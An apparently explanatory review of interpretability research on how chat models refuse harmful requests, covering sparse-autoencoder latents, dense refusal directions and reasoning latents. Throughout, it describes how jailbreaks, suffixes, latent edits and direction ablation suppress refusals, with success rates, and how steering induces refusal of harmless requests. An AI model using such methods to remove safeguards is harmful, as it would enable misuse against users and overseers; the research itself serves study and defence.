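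Yeo and colleagues selected a separate set of latents for each prompt and then measured the effect on that same prompt, so the success rates might be lower on new requests. The comparison between search methods is still fair, because all of them were tested this way.

A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labelled each reply as harmful or not. Yeo and colleagues chose it because matching stock phrases missed many failed replies, and another automatic judge, Llama Guard, flagged nonsense as unsafe. They support the choice with examples but do not report how often the classifier agreed with people, so its error rate is unknown.

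### Side effects in the two models

The edits did more unintended damage to Llama than to Gemma. The table compares editing the 20 latents with removing the dense refusal direction. Prediction error is the model's average loss per token, and the last two rows are in percentage points.

| Change caused by the edit | Gemma, latents | Gemma, dense direction | Llama, latents | Llama, dense direction |
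|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on chat replies | +0.019 | +0.046 | +0.079 | +0.005 |
| Prediction error on general text | +0.039 | +0.092 | +0.120 | +0.029 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics | −2.1 | −2.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Accuracy on science questions | −0.8 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −0.6 |

In Gemma, editing the latents stopped refusals more precisely than removing the dense direction did. In Llama, removing the dense direction was clearly better, so some of the latents' effect there may come from general disruption. Yeo and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to edit cleanly, but size can't be the whole explanation, because removing the dense direction did little harm to Llama.

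In the published version of the paper, Yeo and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit in Gemma. As the edit grew stronger, the rate of harmful replies rose from 29% to 75%, then fell to 70%. Accuracy on science questions stayed at 73% at first, then fell to 69% at the strongest setting.

### From a harmful word to a refusal

Yeo and colleagues next asked whether the models represent harm and refusal separately. They took seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refused, including fraud, physical harm and illegal activity, and found the top 20 latents for each. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven lists. The researchers called the shared latents refusal features and the rest harm features.

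In every category, editing the shared latents while holding the category's own latents at their original values produced more harmful replies than doing the reverse. In Gemma, the shared group was also smaller, with seven latents compared with 13.

In Llama, editing only the category-specific harm latents had little effect. Yeo and colleagues explain that these latents activate on words that indicate a kind of harm, as one for risky behaviour does on "overdosing", and then help activate the shared latents, which peak at the template tokens between the request and the reply. Holding the shared latents fixed breaks this chain, so editing the harm latents should have little effect. The same result would be expected if the harm latents were irrelevant.

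To tell these apart, they edited the harm latents again and let the shared ones respond. With $A$ for the total activity of the shared latents at the template tokens, the suppression rate is

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A_{\text{unedited}} - A_{\text{edited}}}{A_{\text{unedited}}}$$

A rate of 0.5 means the shared latents lost half their activity. The control was a random set of latents 100 times as large as the harm set, which helps make up for the many inactive latents in a random sample.

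| Effect, averaged over seven categories | Harm latents edited | Random latents edited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, suppression of shared latents | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Gemma, drop in probability of starting with "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama, suppression of shared latents | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Llama, drop in probability of starting with "I" | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The harm latents clearly affect the shared ones, but not necessarily because they represent harm. Yeo and colleagues selected both the harm and the shared latents for their closeness to the refusal direction (average cosines of 0.19 and 0.23). Pushing a harm latent below zero therefore subtracts some of the refusal direction, which could lower the shared latents directly. The random latents had no such alignment. A better control would use latents that are equally aligned with the refusal direction but unrelated to harm. Yeo and colleagues also edited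 the harm latents at every token, and editing them only at the word that signals harm would also help.

Lee and colleagues provide some separate support for the first step, because they changed only the prompt and selected latents by their estimated effect on refusal rather than their similarity to it. The group names are less well supported. Neuronpedia's descriptions of some shared latents mention caution or the need for approval, but one in Llama is labelled as being about advertising and another about expertise in the use of fresh produce. The term "refusal feature" describes the effect of editing these latents better than it describes what activates them.

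### What changes during a jailbreak

If refusal depends on this chain, a jailbreak could break it at either step. It might prevent the model from detecting the harm, or prevent the detected harm from activating the shared latents.

Yeo and colleagues tested this on WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes harmful requests in innocent-sounding language. Gemma and Llama each complied with about 70% of these requests. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the requests to make the harm obvious, then compared latents on the disguised and plain versions. For the successful jailbreaks, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain version. Gemma refused 38% of the rewritten requests and Llama 42%, so the comparison leaves out many jailbreaks.

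The table shows the share of their activity that the latents lost when the request was in disguise.

| Latents | Jailbreak succeeded | Jailbreak failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, shared refusal latents | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Gemma, harm latents | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama, shared refusal latents | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama, harm latents | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, the activity of the shared latents fell about four times as much when the jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. The harm latents barely changed in Llama, which suggests that Llama still detected the harm but did not refuse. In Gemma, the harm latents lost about half of their activity, mostly at the template tokens.

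Yeo and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal latents. These figures alone can't establish that, because the researchers chose the pairs by whether the model refused. Any latent that tracks the decision to refuse would be less active on the disguised request, regardless of how the jailbreak changed that decision. The disguise also replaces some of the words that activate harm latents.

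A second experiment avoids the problem of changed words by leaving the request alone and adding a phrase after it, such as one that presents the request as fiction. These phrases lowered the shared latents by 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Editing the harm latents on the same requests lowered the shared latents by 0.50 in Gemma and 0.49 in Llama.

In one Gemma example, Yeo and colleagues tracked the shared latents token by token. The latents' activity dropped sharply at the word that framed the request as fiction, and after that word, editing the harm latents reduced it only a little further. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the framing word acts on the refusal latents much as editing the harm latents does. But a latent's activity can't naturally fall below zero, so once one change has removed most of it, a second can remove little more, even if it works differently. In Llama,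 the words with the largest effects were harder to interpret.

### Probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the shared latents would help a probe generalise to jailbreaks that were not in its training data. They trained probes on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, using either the full activation or only the shared latents, then tested the probes on new harmful requests and on disguised ones that had successfully jailbroken the model.

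In the scoring, "harmless" seems to have counted as the correct label for a successful jailbreak, because the model had responded as if the request were harmless.

| Probe input | Ordinary harmful requests labelled harmful | Successful jailbreaks labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, full activation | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma, shared latents | 88% | 85% |
| Gemma, random latents | 0% | 100% |
| Llama, full activation | 97% | 3% |
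| Llama, shared latents | 83% | 66% |
| Llama, random latents | 99% | 1% |

The probe on the shared latents therefore predicts refusal well, but it would be a poor detector of harmful requests. In Llama, it classified two-thirds of the successful jailbreaks as harmless, while the probe on the full activation classified 97% of them as harmful.

That could be further evidence, obtained without an SAE, that Llama still registers harm during a jailbreak. But a probe on random latents classified 99% of the same jailbreaks as harmful, evidently because it labelled nearly every request that way. Harmless requests would have shown whether the full-activation probe was doing the same, but the test appears to have included none.

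### Restoring what the jailbreak removed

A more direct test is to restore the latents during a jailbreak and see whether the model refuses again. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, tried this with transcoders instead of SAEs. They looked for latents more active on refused requests than on benign ones, and kept those whose removal turned at least one refusal into compliance. An automated attack then reworded refused requests until the model complied.

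Of the 30 latents reported for three chat models, 20 became less active under the jailbreak, one by 80%. This broadly supports the pattern Yeo and colleagues found with different models and a different kind of dictionary. But the latent whose removal ended the most refusals in Gemma 3 4B became 16% more active, so a latent can evidently matter for refusal even if the jailbreak doesn't suppress it.

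Swain and Dutta also suggest that other active latents, such as ones for storytelling, may cause the falls by inhibiting the safety latents. When they amplified the inhibiting latents without changing the request, the models complied with up to 29% of previously refused requests, compared with 5% for random active latents. This supports the idea that inhibition can weaken refusal, although the amplified values may lie outside the natural range.

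Restoring a single latent during a jailbreak rarely brought the refusal back. Swain and Dutta infer that refusal depends on several latents together. But the same result would be expected if that latent fell only as a by-product of the jailbreak, so restoring many latents at once is a more informative test.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, made such an edit as a defence against jailbreaks. They used released SAEs for four chat models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 2,020 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak template. They compared latents only on the words of the request, which were the same in both prompts, so differences in those words can't explain the changes they found.

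For each latent that changed consistently, they computed the average difference $\Delta_j$ between the plain request and the jailbreak, then added it back while the model ran. Because decoding is a simple weighted sum, the whole defence reduces to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{j \in S} \Delta_j\, d_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected latents and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The edit made all four models safer, even against attacks that reworded the request, which the researchers had not used to choose the latents. Robust protection often required tens to hundreds of latents, which may be why restoring a single latent did so little in the transcoder experiments. The main drawback was that the models followed ordinary instructions less well.

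This is the best evidence that the changes a jailbreak makes to latents contribute to its success. It doesn't confirm the role of Yeo and colleagues' shared set, since Assogba and colleagues selected any latent that changed, whether or not it had a known link to refusal. The vector also shifts each latent by a fixed amount whatever its current value, so it can push latents past their levels on the plain request. Restoring the shared latents to exactly those levels would test the original account more directly.

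### Refusal before chat training

Base models refuse some harmful requests even without chat training, so SAEs trained on them are a reasonable place to look for the mechanism behind refusal. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests.

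In the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the dense refusal direction almost eliminated refusals, and adding the chat model's direction increased them. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism these models already had. In LLaMA 1 7B, removing the direction did not work, so it may refuse in some other way.

Several readers objected that modern base models are not trained only on ordinary web text. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's training data, and recent data may contain replies from ChatGPT. LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often with replies that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Pythia 12B, an older open model, had a refusal rate of 13% in a follow-up check. Some refusal probably comes from ordinary text, where people often say they can't help, while the polished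 refusals of newer base models may come more from these changes in training data.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, examined what chat training changes in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs they had trained themselves on the base model. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on harmful than on harmless instructions, first in the base model and then in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only five latents. They then combined the latents in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's list cut it to about 70%.

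Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training makes existing latents active in new situations. Their evidence for repurposing is more direct than Ferrando and colleagues' evidence for the entity latents, because it compares the same latents before and after chat training. They also describe refusal as absent from base models, which conflicts with Kissane and colleagues' results. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Galichin and colleagues did not present the base model's instructions as a conversation with an assistant, so a refusal was a less likely continuation.

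The text used to train an SAE may matter even more than whether the SAE comes from a base or a chat model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs for the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on general text, mostly from the web, and the other on chat transcripts. One latent from the chat-transcript SAE approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 latents from the general-text SAE. That latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the general-text SAE, the latent closest to the refusal direction was active on words such as "bomb". Krzyzanowski had earlier found that the refusal direction was also spread over many latents in a Gemma Scope SAE.

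A dictionary trained on general text may therefore show the first step of the proposed chain, in which latents respond to harmful words, better than the second. The seven shared latents in Gemma could be a fraction of those that carry the decision to refuse. Yeo and colleagues checked how well the dictionary captured that decision by training some of the Gemma Scope SAEs further on chat transcripts, which raised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98. They did not repeat the search for latents with the improved SAEs.

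## Do other methods support the account of refusal?

Yeo and colleagues propose that harm latents activate shared refusal latents, and that jailbreaks suppress these refusal latents. Their account already relies partly on evidence from outside the SAE, because they used a dense refusal direction in their search. Other researchers' tests of dense directions are also relevant to each step of the account.

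### One direction that turns refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the average activation for the harmless set from the average for the harmful set. They did this at each combination of layer and template token after the instruction, which gave many candidate directions. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, without changing much else.

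The result held in all 13 models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and deleting the direction throughout the model stopped most of these refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, a Gemma model replied that yoga could be dangerous when asked for three of its health benefits.

Deleting the direction did little other damage. In the largest model from each of five families, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

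This is strong evidence of control, but the Llama 2 models could still refuse after the edit. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 80% of harmful requests. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it complied with 23%. The two larger Llama 2 models had similar gaps. Apparently, some other part of these models can also produce a refusal.

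It's also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Yeo and colleagues treat harm and refusal as separate steps, so their account holds only if the model represents the two differently.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this without an SAE. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token before the reply. When they left out the template, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B. This fits Yeo and colleagues' finding that the shared latents peak at the template tokens, although the drop could also come from giving a chat model an unfamiliar format.

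To separate harm from refusal, they looked at requests where the two come apart: harmful ones that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They scored each activation $h$ by whether it was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted harmless ones:

$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted scored above zero on average, and harmless requests that it refused scored below zero, so the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model refused.

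Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these tokens and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2. By itself, a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that the two concepts are distinct, because a model could represent the same concept along different directions at different tokens.

A better test used a question for which steering in the two directions should give opposite answers. The researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the usual "No" to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while steering towards refusal left it at "No". For harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness produced "No", but steering away from refusal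 did not.

The refusal direction may therefore have more to do with how the reply starts than with any judgement of the request. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studied refusals as opposed to wrong answers, supports this. It used a base model's SAE to break the refusal direction into a set of latents, and only one of them promoted the opening word that carried the causal effect.

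### Does harm lead to refusal?

Steering towards harmfulness also made models refuse. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless instructions, compared with 100% when steered with the refusal direction. This supports the first link in the SAE account. The test also avoids a weakness in the original one, because Zhao and colleagues did not select their harmfulness direction for its closeness to the refusal direction. But the effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

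They also found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This matches Yeo and colleagues' division of latents into category-specific and shared ones.

Later studies found that harm detection and refusal can be separated, but they reached different conclusions about how the two are linked. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) examined models that reuse the same layers several times. With a single pass through those layers, one model kept 96% of its harm detection but only 16% of its refusal behaviour. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm and refusal signals were nearly at right angles in a multilingual model. Adding the harm direction partway through the model had an effect on refusal words, but this faded before the output.

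*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusal depends on harm in two of four models, though the evidence for one of those two is only correlational. A third model seems to respond to moral content more broadly, and the fourth is unclear. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* (2026) found the harm and refusal directions closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Yeo and colleagues' chain may therefore describe some models and layers better than others.

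### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues also used their harm score to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage of these requests that the score classified correctly.

| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with a computer-optimised suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
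| Jailbreaks using a prompt template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Other harmful requests that the model accepted | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |

The suffixes stopped the models from refusing but barely changed the harm signal, which fits Yeo and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1. The last row of the table also shows results for harmless requests, a control that Yeo and colleagues' probe on full activations apparently lacked. Zhao and colleagues' score classified most of these requests correctly.

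Persuasion often changed the harm signal too, so suppressing refusal is not the only way a jailbreak can work. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the score missed over 40% of the other harmful requests that the models accepted. Perhaps the models did not detect the harm in these requests. Some of the labels are also debatable, because the benchmark they came from includes requests for professional advice.

Arditi and colleagues offer a possible explanation of how the suffixes work. They added one such suffix to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B. At the last token, activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen on harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. If Zhao and colleagues' result also holds in this model, the harm signal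 would still be present at the end of the request, but these heads would no longer pass it to the last token. Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix and one model, and they call the analysis preliminary.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Yeo and colleagues studied only harmful requests, but models refuse for other reasons too. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) computed a separate dense direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and professional advice. Two involve things the model can't do, such as requests that treat it as a person, and two involve incomplete or unanswerable questions. The last is mistakenly refusing harmless requests.

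The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and those for safety and policy were the most similar. But steering Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B along any of them had much the same effect on refusal rates, which rose together for harmful and harmless requests. The style of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

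The similarity is less striking at the steering strengths used for the main results, because most directions made the models refuse nearly everything. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, depending on the direction, which leaves little room for differences. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering and found the same trade-off, with the non-safety directions taking effect more gradually. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates near their starting point of 50%.

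When the researchers deleted the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but refusal rates for the four non-safety kinds remained at about 0.3 to 0.5, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. This is a good reason to treat knowledge refusal and safety refusal as separate behaviours, even though steering strongly along a single direction can produce either.

A second test used a common pool of harmful prompts that each model normally refused. The table shows the percentage of refusals that each deletion ended.

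| Direction deleted | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.8 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| Best of the 11 | 14.1 | 39.1 | 73.5 |
| Direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 81.1 | 69.5 | 87.1 |

The mixed direction worked far better than the others in Gemma and Llama, which suggests that different refusals share a component that the separate directions capture poorly. But the safety direction's weak effect is hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the first test, unless the pool contained few safety-related requests. Arditi and colleagues found much larger effects from a single direction, perhaps partly because they chose it for its effect on refusal.

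### A shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues then used Gemma Scope for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later model than the Llama in their dense experiments. For each kind of refusal, they selected the ten latents whose firing rates at the token just before the reply best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones.

Some latents appeared in the lists for many kinds of refusal, while others appeared in only one or a few. This extends Yeo and colleagues' pattern of shared and specialised latents to refusals that have nothing to do with harm. Steering with the average of a list's decoder directions produced the same trade-off as the dense directions, and random latents had much weaker effects. The shared latents could explain the steering results, since different directions would raise many of the same latents.

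The activity of the top latents also closely reproduced each dense direction, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. Some of this agreement is expected, because the researchers chose the latents by comparing largely the same groups of prompts that define the direction.

The labels fit the account less well. Machine-written descriptions of the shared latents mention harmful requests, prohibited content and disinformation, although these latents were active just before the model replies. The descriptions of some latents concerned harm on one dataset and the model's limitations on another. Comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones can't separate latents for harm from latents for refusal. Joad and colleagues also examined only one token, so their results don't show whether harm latents earlier in the prompt activate the shared ones. They present their edits as tests of relevance,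 not as proof of a causal mechanism.

### More than one route to refusal

A search that starts from one refusal direction could miss any mechanism that doesn't use it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such mechanisms by training directions to control refusal, instead of averaging activations. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone built from a few perpendicular directions $b_i$:

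$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Every model tested had cones with up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions increased.

Two perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. When the researchers deleted one, the model's activations in later layers often lined up less with the other, because those layers compute new values from what remains. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if deleting either left the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal better than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together ended more refusals, and deleting four or more ended more than deleting the single averaged direction.

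These results are evidence against the idea that refusal has only one route, but the model may rarely use a trained direction without intervention. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by optimising prompt suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it, which shows that text can affect the direction, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as deleting the direction did. But the researchers also optimised the suffixes to produce compliance, so the jailbreaks may not have come from suppressing the direction. They also caution that training all the directions on the same target replies may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

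These results are consistent with Yeo and colleagues' evidence that their latents control refusal, but they make it less likely that the latents are the whole mechanism.

### How steering reaches the reply

Different directions may also act through the same later parts of the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how steering changes refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They adapted attribution patching to whole replies by comparing steered and unsteered activations at every token where steering would change the model's choice of word. This avoids relying on the first word of the reply, which had misled Yeo and colleagues' search.

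About 10% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also compared three steering vectors obtained by different methods. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and a set found with one vector worked for the others. This could help explain why Joad and colleagues' directions behave so similarly, although Cheng and colleagues made all three vectors for the same kind of refusal and applied them at the same layer.

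Cheng and colleagues then stopped steering from changing how much the attention heads read from each token, which reduced steering performance by only 8.8% on average. Stopping it instead from changing what the heads copy from each token reduced performance by 64%. Blocking steering's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by 45%, so attention is only part of the explanation, but they did not study the MLPs in detail.

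The small role of the reading weights has a simple partial explanation. Suppose that a head reads token $t$ with weight $a_t$ and transforms the content with a matrix $W$. Steering adds the same vector $\alpha s$ to every token and the weights sum to 1. Leaving out some rescaling, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_t a_t\,W(h_t+\alpha s) = \sum_t a_t\,W h_t + \alpha\,W s$$

The last term is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. But in a natural refusal, information about harm sits at particular tokens, and the head has to attend to those tokens to pass it on. Arditi and colleagues' suffix apparently worked by changing which tokens the heads attended to. Steering can therefore bypass a step that matters when the model isn't steered, so the path by which steering causes refusal is uncertain evidence for the path in a natural refusal.

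Cheng and colleagues also looked at which words the term $Ws$ promotes for individual heads. Some related to refusal, such as "never", and others to harm, such as "malignant", so harm and refusal seem more mixed in these steering vectors than in Zhao and colleagues' two directions.

### Refusal at natural values

Che and Li used a refusal direction to check that their tests could detect an effect at natural values. They built the direction for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or refuse. They then tested it on 100 new prompts.

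| Edit to the refusal direction | Change in refusals (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raised to its average on "refuse" prompts, at one token | +29 | 18 to 39 |
| Lowered to its average on "answer" prompts, at one token | −6 | −11 to −2 |
| Deleted at every layer and token | −45 | −55 to −35 |

Unlike the unknown-entity latent, this direction had a clear effect within its natural range. Setting it to its ordinary value at one token caused many more refusals. Lowering it at that token prevented few refusals, probably because other tokens or later layers can supply the same signal.

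The prompts in this comparison told the model to refuse, so the experiment measured how the model follows that instruction rather than how it responds to harmful requests. It also didn't test the SAE latents, so it remains unclear how much refusal would change if Yeo and colleagues' shared latents were simply set to their values on harmless requests.

### How separable is a refusal latent?

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) turned up a refusal latent in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The model refused more requests across many kinds of harm but became worse at mathematics, which suggests that the latent does not represent refusal alone. The researchers trained their own SAE, with 24,576 latents, and chose the refusal latent from those active in a single reply to a dangerous request. The table compares two strengths of steering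 with adding safety instructions to the prompt.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unedited | Moderate steering | Strong steering | Safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% | 70% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% | 18% |
| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 59% | 36% | 68% |
| School mathematics accuracy | 83% | 70% | 36% | 84% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's answers to the benchmark questions. Instead, the model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it became much more likely to choose option C. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with another SAE they had trained had similar effects. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60% to 80%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

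O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. But when they turned up a latent for Western philosophy in Phi-3 as a control, accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal latent. In one reply, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage is therefore not specific to refusal and could come from holding any latent at a high value throughout the text. If so, the result leaves open whether refusal and reasoning share a feature.

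Deleting Arditi and colleagues' direction does little harm to the model's performance, but that doesn't settle the issue either. Deleting a direction changes little on questions where the model barely uses it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues forced their latent to be active on every question. A fairer test of separability would be to set a refusal latent to the values it takes during real refusals, then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from editing unrelated latents by the same amount.

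## Do released dictionaries reveal features for reasoning?

A refusal usually shows in the first sentence of a reply, but reasoning can run to thousands of words, so it's less clear which parts a latent should track. Most of this research concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that other models rarely reflect on their work, backtrack or explore another approach. These steps tend to come with particular words, such as "wait" and "alternatively", so a latent that only detects those words could be mistaken for one that tracks reasoning.

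### Latents active near "wait" and "maybe"

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) used such words to look for reasoning latents in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.1 8B on the output of its larger R1 model. They trained their own 65,536-latent SAE for layer 19 on a mixture of ordinary chats and R1's reasoning. Other researchers could test the finding once the SAE was public.

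They chose the words by comparing how often each one appeared in R1's solutions and in standard solutions to the same problems. They dropped most words that are also common in books, read some of the reasoning, and settled on ten: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

They then measured how much of the dictionary's total activity each latent accounts for near these words and elsewhere. If $\mu_j$ is the average value of latent $j$ on a set of tokens, its share is $s_j = \mu_j / \sum_i \mu_i$, and its score is

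$$\text{ReasonScore}_j = s_j^{\text{near}}\,H_j^{0.7} - s_j^{\text{elsewhere}}$$

"Near" means from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it. The factor $H_j$ measures how evenly the latent's activity is spread over the ten words. With $p_j(r)$ for the fraction of that activity near word $r$,

$$H_j = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_j(r)\,\log p_j(r)$$

$H_j$ equals 1 if the latent is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one. If it is equally active near two of them, $H_j$ is 0.30 and the first term of the score shrinks to 43% of its size. The formula therefore penalises a latent that detects only "wait", but not one that detects all ten words.

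Galichin and colleagues read the texts on which each of the 200 highest-scoring latents was active and checked which output words each latent promoted. They kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They also found similar latents in a reasoning model from the Nemotron family.

To test whether the ten words matter, they banned the model from writing them. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, fell to 20.0%, compared with an average of 48.6% when they banned ten random words instead. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks, with 86.6% against 89.4% on MATH-500 and 41.9% against 48.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The words evidently help the model reason, perhaps because it is more likely to correct itself after writing "wait", but this experiment did not involve the latents.

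### Longer reasoning and higher scores

The researchers then steered with individual latents. With $f_j^{\max}$ for the highest value that they had observed for latent $j$, they added twice that amount of its decoder direction at every step:

$$h' = h + 2 f_j^{\max} d_j$$

In one example, the question was how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". The unedited model listed the letters once and answered three. The steered model recounted them several times, expressed doubt about its spelling, and briefly settled on two before also answering three.

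They first tried steering with each of the 46 latents on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested the nine, plus latent 3942, which shortened the reasoning, on all three benchmarks, and published results for seven of these ten. Accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the most common of four answers was right. Without steering, it was 53.3% on AIME with about 12,400 tokens of reasoning, 93.2% on MATH-500 with about 3,900, and 50.0% on GPQA with about 7,900. The table shows how steering changed accuracy (in percentage points) and the length of the reasoning (in percent).

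| Latent steered | Accuracy, AIME | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, GPQA | Length, AIME | Length, MATH-500 | Length, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 | −0.2 | −3.5 | −10% | −13% | −15% |
| 4395 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +19% | +5% | +8% |
| 16441 | +6.7 | +1.8 | +4.0 | +13% | +5% | +5% |
| 16778 | +3.4 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +14% | +21% | +14% |
| 25953 | +6.7 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +3% | +8% | +3% |
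| 46691 | +3.4 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +13% | +8% | +1% |
| 61104 | +13.4 | +1.8 | +3.0 | −3% | −8% | −5% |

The clearest effect is on length. Latent 16778 made the reasoning 14% to 21% longer, depending on the benchmark, and four other latents also lengthened it on all three benchmarks.

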